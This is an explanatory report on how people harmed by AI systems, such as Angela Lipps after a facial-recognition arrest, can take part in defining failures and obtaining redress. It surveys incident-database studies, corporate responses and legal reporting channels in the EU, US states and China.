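# Giving people harmed by AI systems a role in defining and redressing failures

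## What it means to give harmed people a role

When an AI system harms someone, the company that built it or the organisation that used it usually decides whether the outcome counts as a failure and what to do about it. The person harmed may not be told what was decided. Several procedures can give that person a role: channels for reporting harm, reviews of what went wrong, meetings between the two sides, ombudsmen (independent offices that investigate complaints free of charge), lawsuits and compensation schemes. These procedures differ considerably in how much influence they give the person harmed.

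Xiao, Zou and colleagues' *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) defines an AI harm as a setback to the interests of a person or group that results from the design, deployment or use of an AI system. This definition covers loss of liberty as well as loss of money, and it includes harm to people who never used the system.

### One arrest, two decisions

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 on suspicion of bank fraud in and around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Sottile traced how this happened in a CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. A suspect in one of the frauds had used a fake identity card. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photo through Clearview AI, a face-search product that uses billions of photos scraped from the internet, and it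 returned Lipps as a possible match. West Fargo shared the report with Fargo's police, whose detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the banks' surveillance photos. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later conceded that the face on a fake card may not belong to the person carrying it.

A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and police in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July. She spent over three months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of an unrelated probation matter, according to some accounts. She was then held in a North Dakota jail on a $100,000 bond that she could not pay. Her North Dakota lawyer found bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and the jail released her on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home, her car and other belongings, according to the legal complaint that ABC News described in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft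 after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

Zibolski was the first to say whether any of this was a failure, and he spoke for the department that had sought the charges. In mid-March 2026 he told a local broadcaster that he did not believe his department had made mistakes, and that he still did not know what involvement Lipps had, if any (Flag Family Media, *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*). About a week later he acknowledged mistakes. He had learned in the meantime where the match came from, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He apologised for any effect on trust in the community, but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

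The chief changed his verdict between those two statements after learning something about his own department's procedure, though nothing about what had happened to Lipps had changed. He was also in charge of deciding the facts. His department maintained that it first heard of her detention on 5 December, but Kramer reported in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that an email had told six Fargo detectives of the arrest in July. Zibolski said in remarks published by the Fargo radio station KFGO (2026) that the department's internal review might end without discipline because he had found no malicious or intentional conduct.

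The decision about what to do for her was made in much the same way. The department changed its rules on facial recognition, and city commissioners met privately with their attorney to discuss a possible lawsuit. Lipps's lawyers had asked for an admission of wrongdoing and a statement that she had no part in the frauds. Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that they had received neither by September, when she sued. She is seeking $10 million. According to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026), the city denies all her allegations and wants the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would stop her from bringing it again. The prosecutor had dropped the charges against Lipps without prejudice, so prosecutors can file them again.

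A lawsuit takes both decisions away from the deployer, at least in principle. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar claim by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio has not won yet, but a court, rather than the police department, has now stated what would count as a failure.

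### Terms

Lipps is the *harmed person*. The term covers anyone who suffers a loss or injury from an AI system's output or use, including people who never used it and bereaved relatives. Clearview AI is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system on or with people. Who that was in this case is arguable, because West Fargo's police ran the search and Fargo's police acted on it. Lipps is suing only the city of Fargo and Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the warrant, and she does not accuse Heck of using the software himself.

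A *failure* is an outcome that someone with a recognised say judges the system should not have produced. This definition has to depend on who is judging. Clearview's software returned a face that resembled the one on the card, which is roughly what its makers designed it to do. West Fargo's police described the result as a potential suspect with features similar to Lipps's. An engineer could log that as a correct output and a detective could call it a useful lead, but Lipps lost her home over it. No technical test settles which of these descriptions is recorded.

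An *incident* is an event, recorded by a company, regulator or database, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. An event can be recorded as an incident without anyone having judged it a failure, and a harm that nobody records is not an incident. Zibolski said in March 2026 that he had not known about the Lipps arrest until inquiries arrived a week or two earlier, about eight months after it took place. Xiao and colleagues caution that the public repository they studied may also overlook less visible harms, because it relies mainly on news reports and other public sources.

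*Standing* is a recognised right to be heard and answered in a procedure; in court it means the right to bring a claim. Lipps had standing as the defendant in the criminal case and now asserts it as the plaintiff in her suit. A person in her position usually has no standing in an internal police review.

### People who use a system and people on the other end

Some harmed people were using the AI system when it harmed them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of the chains of companies behind AI products, mentions customers whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about the airline's policies. Such a customer knows that a chatbot gave the answer and which company to complain to.

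Lipps had no such starting point, and Kimberlee Williams had even less. Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group that is pressing her case, says that a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and that somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software, which returned Williams's name. The detective then told the court that she had been "identified", without saying how. On this account, neither Williams nor the magistrate who approved the warrant could have known that software had identified her. Nobody has established who ran the search or which product they used.

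In April 2026, the group counted Williams as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a mistaken face match. The count can only include people who learned that a face match led to their arrest.

This is worse when the harmed person is several steps removed from the system. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses one company's software to transcribe doctors' dictation and another's to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents speak them. The errors enter patients' records, which the sepsis software uses to estimate risk, and doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients. A harmed patient would have no reason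 to suspect the transcription update, and even the company that sells the sepsis software might not know that its product depends on the transcription software.

So a complaint button inside an app can help the airline's customer but is useless to the patient or to Williams. People who are affected by a system but don't use it need to be told about it before they can make much use of any other right. The Fargo Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), partly meets this need. It requires officers to document every face search in the case report, where a defence lawyer might find it. It does not require them to inform the person the software matched, or to hear that person's side before seeking charges.

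### Four kinds of redress

*Redress* is any response meant to put a harm right. Hopkins and colleagues divide it into four kinds. *Recourse* is action by either the responsible party or the harmed party to halt the harm. *Repair* corrects the harm, to return the harmed party to their earlier state. *Reparation* compensates for the loss. *Prevention* stops the harm from happening or, after the event, from happening again. Ideally, a harmed person would get all four.

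In their account, whether any of these remedies is delivered depends on two conditions. The first is *consensus*, which means that the actors whose agreement is necessary accept the remedy, or someone effectively compels them to. The second is *achievability*, which means that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible, given the limits of the people and systems involved.

Lipps's bank records made recourse possible, but it came late. Fargo police said that the detective, the state's attorney and the judge "mutually agreed" to dismiss the charges. The recourse was also incomplete, since the charges may return.

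Repair has gone worst, partly because no one can give her back five months. A statement clearing her name would take almost no effort to issue, but the lack of consensus is blocking it. The police say they still do not know who was involved in the frauds. One of her lawyers, Dane DeKrey, told Ratanpal that there had been "no formal retraction of the cloud of suspicion" over his client.

The $10 million claim seeks reparation. The city does not agree that it owes anything, so a court would have to compel it to pay, and the law may not allow that. In the United States, officials can often invoke qualified immunity, a doctrine that shields them from personal liability, though the judge in Osorio's case held that the detective could not rely on it at that stage.

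The department acted to prevent further errors within a day or so of the chief's admission, probably because it could rewrite its own rules without anyone else's consent. Under the policy of 25 March 2026, a face match is only an investigative lead. Officers may not arrest anyone on a match alone, and they may not use other police forces' or private companies' systems. A supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the identification before a case goes to a prosecutor. These rules are sensible, but written rules may not be enough. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, already treated face matches as leads that could not establish identity, but its detective still arrested the wrong man.

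Hopkins and colleagues deliberately leave recognition that a harm occurred out of their typology. They treat it as a precondition of redress, while acknowledging that other scholars count it as a form of redress. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, list acknowledgment among the four goals of a response to AI harm, along with remedy, which they found in only 15% of 1,060 incidents. The Lipps case suggests that the distinction is hard to maintain. A general admission that errors occurred does seem to be only a precondition, but a specific statement that Lipps had nothing to do with the crime would restore part of what she lost, and so it would count as repair.

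Consensus gets harder as the number of parties grows. West Fargo's police said that they had shared the match at Fargo's request and had never sought charges against Lipps. According to FindLaw, Zibolski pointed out that the state's attorney's office had filed for the warrant and that a judge had found probable cause. Each of these statements may well be true. Hopkins and colleagues describe the same pattern among companies, where each can plausibly blame another and the harmed person goes from one support channel to the next without finding anyone who can help.

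*Compounded harm* is the further harm an institution causes by how it responds to an initial harm. Lipps was first harmed by her wrongful arrest. Nobody in Fargo will formally withdraw the suspicion against her, so it has followed her since her release and compounded that harm.

### Degrees of influence

A "role" for harmed people can mean anything from a comment form to a veto. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

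*Being heard* means somebody with power over the decision receives the harmed person's account and has to consider it. Lipps reached this point in December 2025, after almost five months in custody, when her lawyer told Fargo police about his evidence and arranged for them to interview her.

*Being answered* means that the institution owes her a reasoned response to what she said. Her lawyers asked the authorities for an admission and a statement, and got neither. Zibolski told reporters, rather than her, why he would not apologise.

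*Sharing in the decision* means that the outcome needs her agreement as well as the institution's. When the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to drop the charges, they did not list her among those who had consented. A settlement, by contrast, requires both sides to agree. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, obtained one from the city in 2024 with the ACLU's help.

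*Deciding* means that her judgment settles the matter. Harmed people can seldom decide anything except their own next step, such as whether to sue or accept an offer.

A person can stand at different points on this scale for the two decisions. Someone who settles a claim shares in deciding what the other side will pay but may have no say in whether the system failed, since settlements often leave fault undecided. A lawsuit gives people a strong right to be heard and answered, but a judge or jury makes the decision. Osorio made a court take up the question of how to define the failure in his case, without defining it himself. How much authority harmed people should have over defining failures is disputed, but a procedure that offers only a hearing should not be described as sharing power.

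### Where the evidence comes from

Few such procedures exist specifically for AI, and most are too new to have a track record. Hospitals, criminal justice systems and complaint offices have run comparable ones for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. Governments have also had to compensate large groups of people harmed by the governments' own faulty software.

None of these settings matches AI exactly. A hospital generally knows which patient it injured, but a police force that trusts a false match may believe it has caught a criminal. A meeting between offender and victim requires an identifiable offender, and Lipps would have to choose among two police forces, a prosecutor, a judge and a software company. Government software is probably the closest match, because officials used it on people who had not chosen it and often could not see how it reached its result.

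## What usually happens after an AI system harms someone

Nobody keeps a full record of what happens to people after an AI system harms them. The closest substitutes are a few public databases of incidents, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news reports. Several research teams have used these databases to study what followed each incident. The count by Xiao and colleagues is the most useful here because they recorded who took each action as well as what the action was.

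### What followed 1,060 incidents

The study used the AIAAIC repository, an independent public record of "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies" that volunteers around the world maintain. It included all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024. Three researchers read every summary and noted what people did after the incident. They judged that 671 incidents had led to something tangible, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences, and drew 200 of these at random to build a classification.

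They arrived at ten types of action and grouped them under four goals: *acknowledgment* (making the harm visible), *attribution* (establishing who is responsible), *remedy* (punishment or compensation), and *reform* (changing the system or the rules around it). They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to check every case for each type of action. On a sample of 200 cases that people had also labelled, the model was right 87% of the time about whether an action had occurred and 79% of the time about who had taken it.

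Acknowledgment occurred in 54% of incidents, attribution in 47%, reform in 28%, and remedy in only 15%. The individual actions within these categories are more informative than the category totals. The last two columns of the table below give the share of all incidents in which harmed people took the action themselves.

| Action | Share of incidents | Who took it most often | Affected users | Affected non-users |
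|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 51.0% | Companies | 0 | 0 |
| Investigation | 33.7% | Regulators and government | 0.1% | 0 |
| Legal action | 16.6% | Affected users | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Content removal or product recall | 11.4% | Companies | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment (fines, bans, dismissals) | 10.8% | Regulators and government | 0 | 0 |
| Design change | 10.6% | Companies | 0 | 0 |
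| Public outcry | 9.0% | General public | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Change of law or policy | 7.5% | Regulators and government | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation | 6.1% | Companies | 0.1% | 0 |
| Discontinuation of the product or feature | 4.4% | Companies | 0 | 0 |

Any statement counted toward the first goal, "acknowledgment," whether it was an apology, a promise or even a denial. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. In many cases the statement was the only public response.

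The 15% figure for remedy also overstates how often harmed people were compensated, because it combines compensation with punishment, and fines generally go to a public body rather than to the person harmed. Harmed people received money or some other material benefit in only 65 incidents, or 6%. But some of what counts as reform does help them directly. If a company takes down a fake nude image, the person depicted gets what Hopkins and colleagues would call recourse.

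### Where harmed people appear

Harmed people respond in two ways, through lawsuits and public outcry. Affected users took legal action in 84 incidents, people who had never used the system in 27, advocacy groups in 44 and regulators in 23. These counts, from Xiao and colleagues, conflict with the claim in their discussion that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often than those directly affected. They also note that lawsuits are slow and favour people with resources. Their examples of affected people who sued include a film star and a group of published authors.

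The zero for harmed people in the table's compensation row is weak evidence that they had no role. The coding captures who carried out an action, and a harmed person normally receives compensation rather than paying it, so she would be missing from that row even if she had negotiated the sum herself. The row for investigations is stronger evidence. Regulators, journalists and companies all investigated a fair number of incidents, while affected users investigated only one. Some of them may have given evidence to an investigator without the coding capturing it, but hardly any started or ran an inquiry. There was also almost no sign that anyone had consulted affected people about a redesign.

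Cooperation of any kind was uncommon. In only 304 incidents (29%) did more than one kind of party take part in the same action.

### How far to trust the percentages

The repository relies on news reports, and publicity is one reason companies respond, so people whose cases never reach the press probably get less than these figures suggest. But the figures also understate compensation, because volunteers can't record refunds made quietly or settlements kept confidential. It is hard to tell which error is larger for compensation. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the zeros on design and policy, since a company that had consulted the people it harmed would have some reason to publicise it.

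The model also misclassified some cases. In a check of 20 cases for each action, it was 80% accurate on whether compensation had occurred and 67% accurate on who had started a lawsuit. With 20 cases, a single error changes the accuracy by five points. The true rate of compensation could easily be a few points away from 6%. It may also rise with time, because few of the lawsuits had ended when the researchers checked.

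A much larger dataset does not settle what usually happens after an AI system harms someone. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from the AIAAIC repository, the AI Incident Database, and a monitor of news reports run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They used a language model to list the responses mentioned in one news article per entry. The model found none for 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident. It then sorted the responses in 6,893 of the remaining entries.

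The most common single label in the larger study was investigation, which applied to 30% to 43% of the sorted entries, depending on the database. That is close to the 34% in the smaller study. Legal and regulatory action was higher, at 34% to 45%, partly because the OECD's monitor contains many such entries.

Financial and market measures appeared in 13% to 16% of sorted entries, but this figure is not directly comparable to the earlier rate of compensation, which was at most half as high. It includes decisions to stop selling a product or remove it from an app store, and it leaves out entries without any response. Including those entries lowers the share to roughly 9% to 11%. Popchanovska and colleagues also used only one article for each entry, usually the first one linked, so they will have missed payments that took years to arrive. They did not separate promised actions from completed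 ones.

The study adds little about the role of harmed people because it has no separate count for them. A bereaved family's lawsuit has the same label as a criminal prosecution.

### Companies answer when someone asks

Two other studies show that companies seldom volunteer information, even though half of all incidents produce a statement.

In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began to tag official responses from developers and deployers, hoping that companies would explain their failures so that others could learn from them. By March 2025 the database held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, and editors had tagged 163 of those reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) read everything attached to those 48 incidents and concluded that only five of the 163 reports fitted the database's definition of a response, which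 requires a direct and proactive public acknowledgment from the party allegedly responsible.

One of the five was a blog post by Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Both companies said they intended to learn, but neither explained what it would do differently. Most of the remaining reports contained either reactions from third parties or remarks that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. In those remarks, companies often blamed somebody else. After a hospital found that a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves.

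The 51% figure and the five reports are compatible because Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement by a company, including a denial in reply to a reporter's question.

Companies have a legal reason to be franker with investors. Those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents for which the company involved had made filings both before and after the event. It sorted incidents and filings by 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and checked whether the company had named the type that matched the incident, even if it had not mentioned the incident itself.

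Even by this lenient test, in half of the incidents companies had not named the relevant risk before or after the event. They reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%. Companies had disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Discrimination and privacy fell in between. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. People who suffer discrimination can complain or sue, whereas nobody in particular has a claim when the general quality of information declines. The wording of the filings fits this explanation. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or failing systems, the relevant passages named only the company as the party that would suffer.

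Disclosure has improved quickly. In 2022, companies never named the type of risk involved in 68% of incidents. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 26%. But most of the new text is generic. Only 23 incidents led a company to revise its filing to mention the technology, product or harm concerned. The study also leaves out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

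Richards and colleagues also found some evidence, which they call tentative, that organisations get better responses than individuals. Microsoft published a blog post when its chatbot Tay harmed users, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. This is only one pair of cases. They found just one case of a government body responding to harm it had caused members of the public. Detroit's police changed their facial recognition rules after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

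Their most surprising claim is that a known culprit does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and used the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9% of the database and 29% of those with responses. The second comparison is partly an artefact, because when there was no company to respond, the editors tagged reactions from victims, parents and politicians. The comparison is good evidence that such cases provoke a public reaction, but not that anonymous offenders are easier to hold to account.

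### When harmed people press their case

The database counts don't separate people who demanded something from people who never tried. For *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) selected 43 disputes in which identifiable people or groups had made concrete demands of an identifiable organisation. They reconstructed each dispute from press reports, official statements and legal documents.

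Organisations usually resisted when challenged. They denied responsibility, played down the harm, argued that the challenger had no right to bring the case, defended the algorithm as the better option, kept its workings secret, or conceded a little and delayed the rest. When a user reported that the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association gave harmful advice, a vice president compounded the harm by accusing her of making it up. The association acknowledged the problem only after others had confirmed it.

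The studies differ sharply on how common denial is. Pi and colleagues recorded a denial of responsibility, or a denial or playing down of harm, in 26 of their 43 cases. Popchanovska and colleagues found denial in only 3% to 4% of the entries they classified. Much of the difference comes from method. Pi and colleagues deliberately collected disputes, while Popchanovska and colleagues had a single article to go on for each entry. The latter expect to have undercounted evasion, since silence and delay rarely make news, so their low figure should not reassure people who are about to make a complaint.

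Pressing a case seems to improve the odds of a remedy, though by less than one might hope. The same list shows compensation or restitution in seven of the 43 disputes. The organisation abandoned the system in 16 (37%), compared with 4% of incidents in the AIAAIC data. That gap is inflated because the researchers drew some of their cases from an earlier study of abandoned algorithms. Still, organisations sometimes seem to abandon a system without paying the people it harmed.

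How quickly an organisation put things right depended heavily on whether it had an easy alternative to the system. In August 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places for many British students. The harm was immediate, everyone knew the cause, and teachers' assessments could be used instead. After protests and legal threats, the government reinstated the teachers' grades within days. In 2012, disabled people in Idaho challenged the formula behind their care budgets. They won a settlement in 2017 that required a new formula, but the state had still not finished replacing the old one in 2026.

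Harmed people can also have influence that the counts miss. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of its female students had circulated. Richards and colleagues describe how parents organised meetings and pressed the school to act, while one 14-year-old student started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to lobby for legislation. In 2025 New Jersey made deceptive deepfakes a crime, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against deepfake abuse. The students had helped to define a failure that the law had not clearly recognised, but a coding scheme that records who changed the law would credit the legislators. The zeros for affected people in the policy row above may therefore understate their influence. But Pi and colleagues list no compensation or restitution for the students.

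## Channels through which harmed people can report

People harmed by AI need somewhere to report it, even if they have no lawyer or journalist on their case. Companies, regulators and volunteers all run channels for reports about AI. These channels differ in who may file, what counts as reportable, what the operator must do with a report, and what the person who filed it hears back. The rules behind the public channels cover the first three in some detail but barely cover the last.

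### What AI companies accept

The feedback button under a chatbot's answer is the easiest channel to find. It attaches a complaint to a conversation, so only someone who can see that conversation can use it. Support and appeal forms mostly serve account holders with problems such as charges, lost access or suspensions. Neither the button nor the forms help someone like Lipps, who never used the system that harmed her.

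Flaw-reporting programmes take reports from outsiders and often pay for them, but they cover faults in the system. In 2023 OpenAI opened a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding security holes. It excluded the content of its models' answers unless a security hole was involved, and directed those complaints to a separate form. Google made a similar distinction when it opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. An attack that made an assistant leak private data could earn a reward, while harmful content was to be reported through in-product feedback. Meta extended its bounty in 2023 to privacy and security problems in language models, such as ways to extract training data. Anthropic went further towards safety in 2024 by paying for "universal jailbreaks", ways of defeating a model's safeguards across many dangerous subjects.

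These were the programmes' opening terms, and companies often revise such terms. All the programmes offered rewards for reports of faults that the company could confirm. A non-user could file a report if she had the skill to demonstrate the fault. Someone whom a chatbot once falsely described as a criminal has been harmed, but she may be unable to reproduce the error.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some developers had no channel for users or the public to report harm. Existing forms did not always record what the harm was. Unusually, China requires providers of generative AI to let users report problems, under a regulation of August 2023. Elsewhere, companies generally decide which reports to accept and whether to reply.

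### Who may use the public channels

The main public channels stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Channel | Who may file | What is reportable | What the operator does | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | Editors screen submissions and publish entries | Private and voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers, sometimes deployers | "Serious incidents" | Regulator must act within seven days | Enacted, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
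| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models; any member of the public | "Critical safety incidents" | State emergency office collects reports and publishes yearly summaries from 2027 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same groups as in California | "Critical safety incidents" | State office must review developers' reports and may review the public's | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
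| New York attorney general's portal | AI workers and others with inside knowledge | Unsafe or illegal practices | Attorney general may investigate or sue | Open, under existing powers |
| Chinese internet regulator's AI section | Anyone | 14 categories of violation | Reporting centre accepts reports from the public | Open since June 2026, as part of an enforcement campaign |

Of these channels, the AI Incident Database defines incidents most broadly but has the least power, because it cannot compel a company to do anything. Wei and Heim note that most of its leading contributors come from civil society, with little involvement from industry or government. A person whose story nobody has published also has little to submit to its editors.

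Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product safety. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or identifies people remotely by their faces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Harmed people have no part in the Article 73 procedure, but Article 85 gives individuals a separate right to complain to the regulator.

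The duty does not bind anyone yet. It was originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. A different article of the Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, including the most powerful ones behind chatbots, and their developers report to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

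New York's portal is for insiders such as AI workers, whom Attorney General Letitia James urged in a September 2026 alert to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished. *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) presents the portal as new, but *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) describes an alert that directed workers to the attorney general's whistleblower portal. The alert created no new rights. James relies on existing powers over data security, privacy, fraud and hacking, and will also enforce the RAISE Act from January.

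Harmed people may still benefit, because in the hypothetical sepsis case an engineer at the transcription company might have seen the error rate rise, which no patient could. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) reported that James also set up a unit in November to protect residents' safety and privacy from AI harms.

### What counts as reportable

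The EU defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a higher threshold for reporting breaches of rights than for reporting harm to health. One person's longer stay in hospital or serious psychological illness can count as serious harm to health, but a breach of rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale". The draft gives the example of a facial recognition system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds. If the AI system is itself a medical device, Article 73 covers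 only breaches of rights.

Lipps's arrest would probably fail that test if it had happened in Europe, because her loss of liberty, though grave, happened to one person after one match. She could perhaps claim harm to property instead. The developer could also blame the detectives for trusting the match, since the draft leaves out incidents that result from unexpected errors by the people using the system.

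The Commission argues that without the filter, authorities would receive a flow of reports that require no action. This is a reasonable concern for a legal duty that covers a whole market, but a weaker reason to ignore single cases altogether, because a large-scale breach usually comes to light through people who each know only their own case. Wei and Heim suggest that channels for users can set a lower reporting threshold than compulsory channels do.

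California's threshold is much higher. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident in which people come to harm. Two involve death or bodily injury, either after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or after the developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI harm starts with protecting whistleblowers* gave the same figures when the law, SB 53, was still a bill.

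Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers* notes that even above that threshold, the law excludes risks from information that was already publicly accessible in a similar form, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Any member of the public may file a report, but almost none of the people harmed so far would have a qualifying incident to report. A parent who believes that a chatbot encouraged a child's suicide would struggle to fit the death into any of these definitions. The required contents of a report are another obstacle. According to CounselStack, a legal database, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. An outsider can supply the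 first two. No required field covers what the person lost or what she wants done about it.

The Chinese categories are closer to everyday harm. Seven concern AI services and seven concern content, according to the notice in Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026). People can report unregistered models, unsafe training data, missing labels on AI-generated material, impersonation and violations of children's rights. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also wants reports of AI-distorted versions of classic works and of what it calls "digital swill". The list is therefore mostly about breaches of rules on content and registration. It easily covers the use of someone's deepfaked face to sell a product, but not a credit-scoring model's wrongful rejection of an applicant.

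### What happens after filing

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a developer to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if infrastructure is disrupted or the breach is widespread across several EU countries. The first report can be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it could do all of this, reporting included, without speaking to the person it harmed. The regulator has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

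Article 73 could still help a harmed person who later sues. It bars the developer from altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. The draft guidance gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. The harmed person would need the original data and logs as evidence, though Article 73 gives her no right to see them.

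In California, developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The public will see anonymised, aggregated information once a year.

New York's RAISE Act ordinarily gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to IRMI, an insurance-education publisher, the Act says the state office "shall" review what developers submit and "may" review what the public submits. The office could therefore comply without reading any report from a harmed person. The Act also exempts incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, so a harmed person could not use that law to find out what a developer had filed about their case. The Act gives them no right to sue over a violation, although it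 leaves rights under other laws intact.

China's internet reporting network received 19.46 million reports in August 2025, before its AI section opened, according to Huanqiu's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025). Websites and platforms received about 18.4 million of these, and the central reporting centre received 426,000. The monthly bulletins do not break the totals down by category, according to *China — CIIRC online-report statistics*, a site that tracks them, so outsiders will not be able to tell how many people use the AI section unless the bulletins change. The notice announcing the section lists a hotline, a website, an app and social media accounts, but contains nothing about replies.

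### Learning, accountability and the missing third goal

Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power, and described their design along seven dimensions: the policy goal; who sends and receives reports; whether the incidents concern safety, security or rights; whether they must involve actual harm or can be near misses or hazards; whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory; who learns the reporter's identity; and what the receiver does after getting a report.

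A reporting system's goal shapes most of the other choices in its design. A system for *safety learning* needs candid reports, so it has to promise not to punish the people who send them, whereas one for *accountability* exists to hold someone responsible. Few systems manage both, because people will not volunteer information that could bring them a fine. Neither goal includes redress for the harmed person or requires anyone to reply to her, which probably explains why so few rules mention a reply.

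Compulsory reporting by companies can still help people who never file a report themselves. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Loosely drafted reporting thresholds, such as "on a large scale", also give companies room to stay silent.

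The usual model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, not the airline regulator, runs the system and removes identifying details from reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use a report to punish anyone. When the US railway regulator copied the design, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part than the railways were, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

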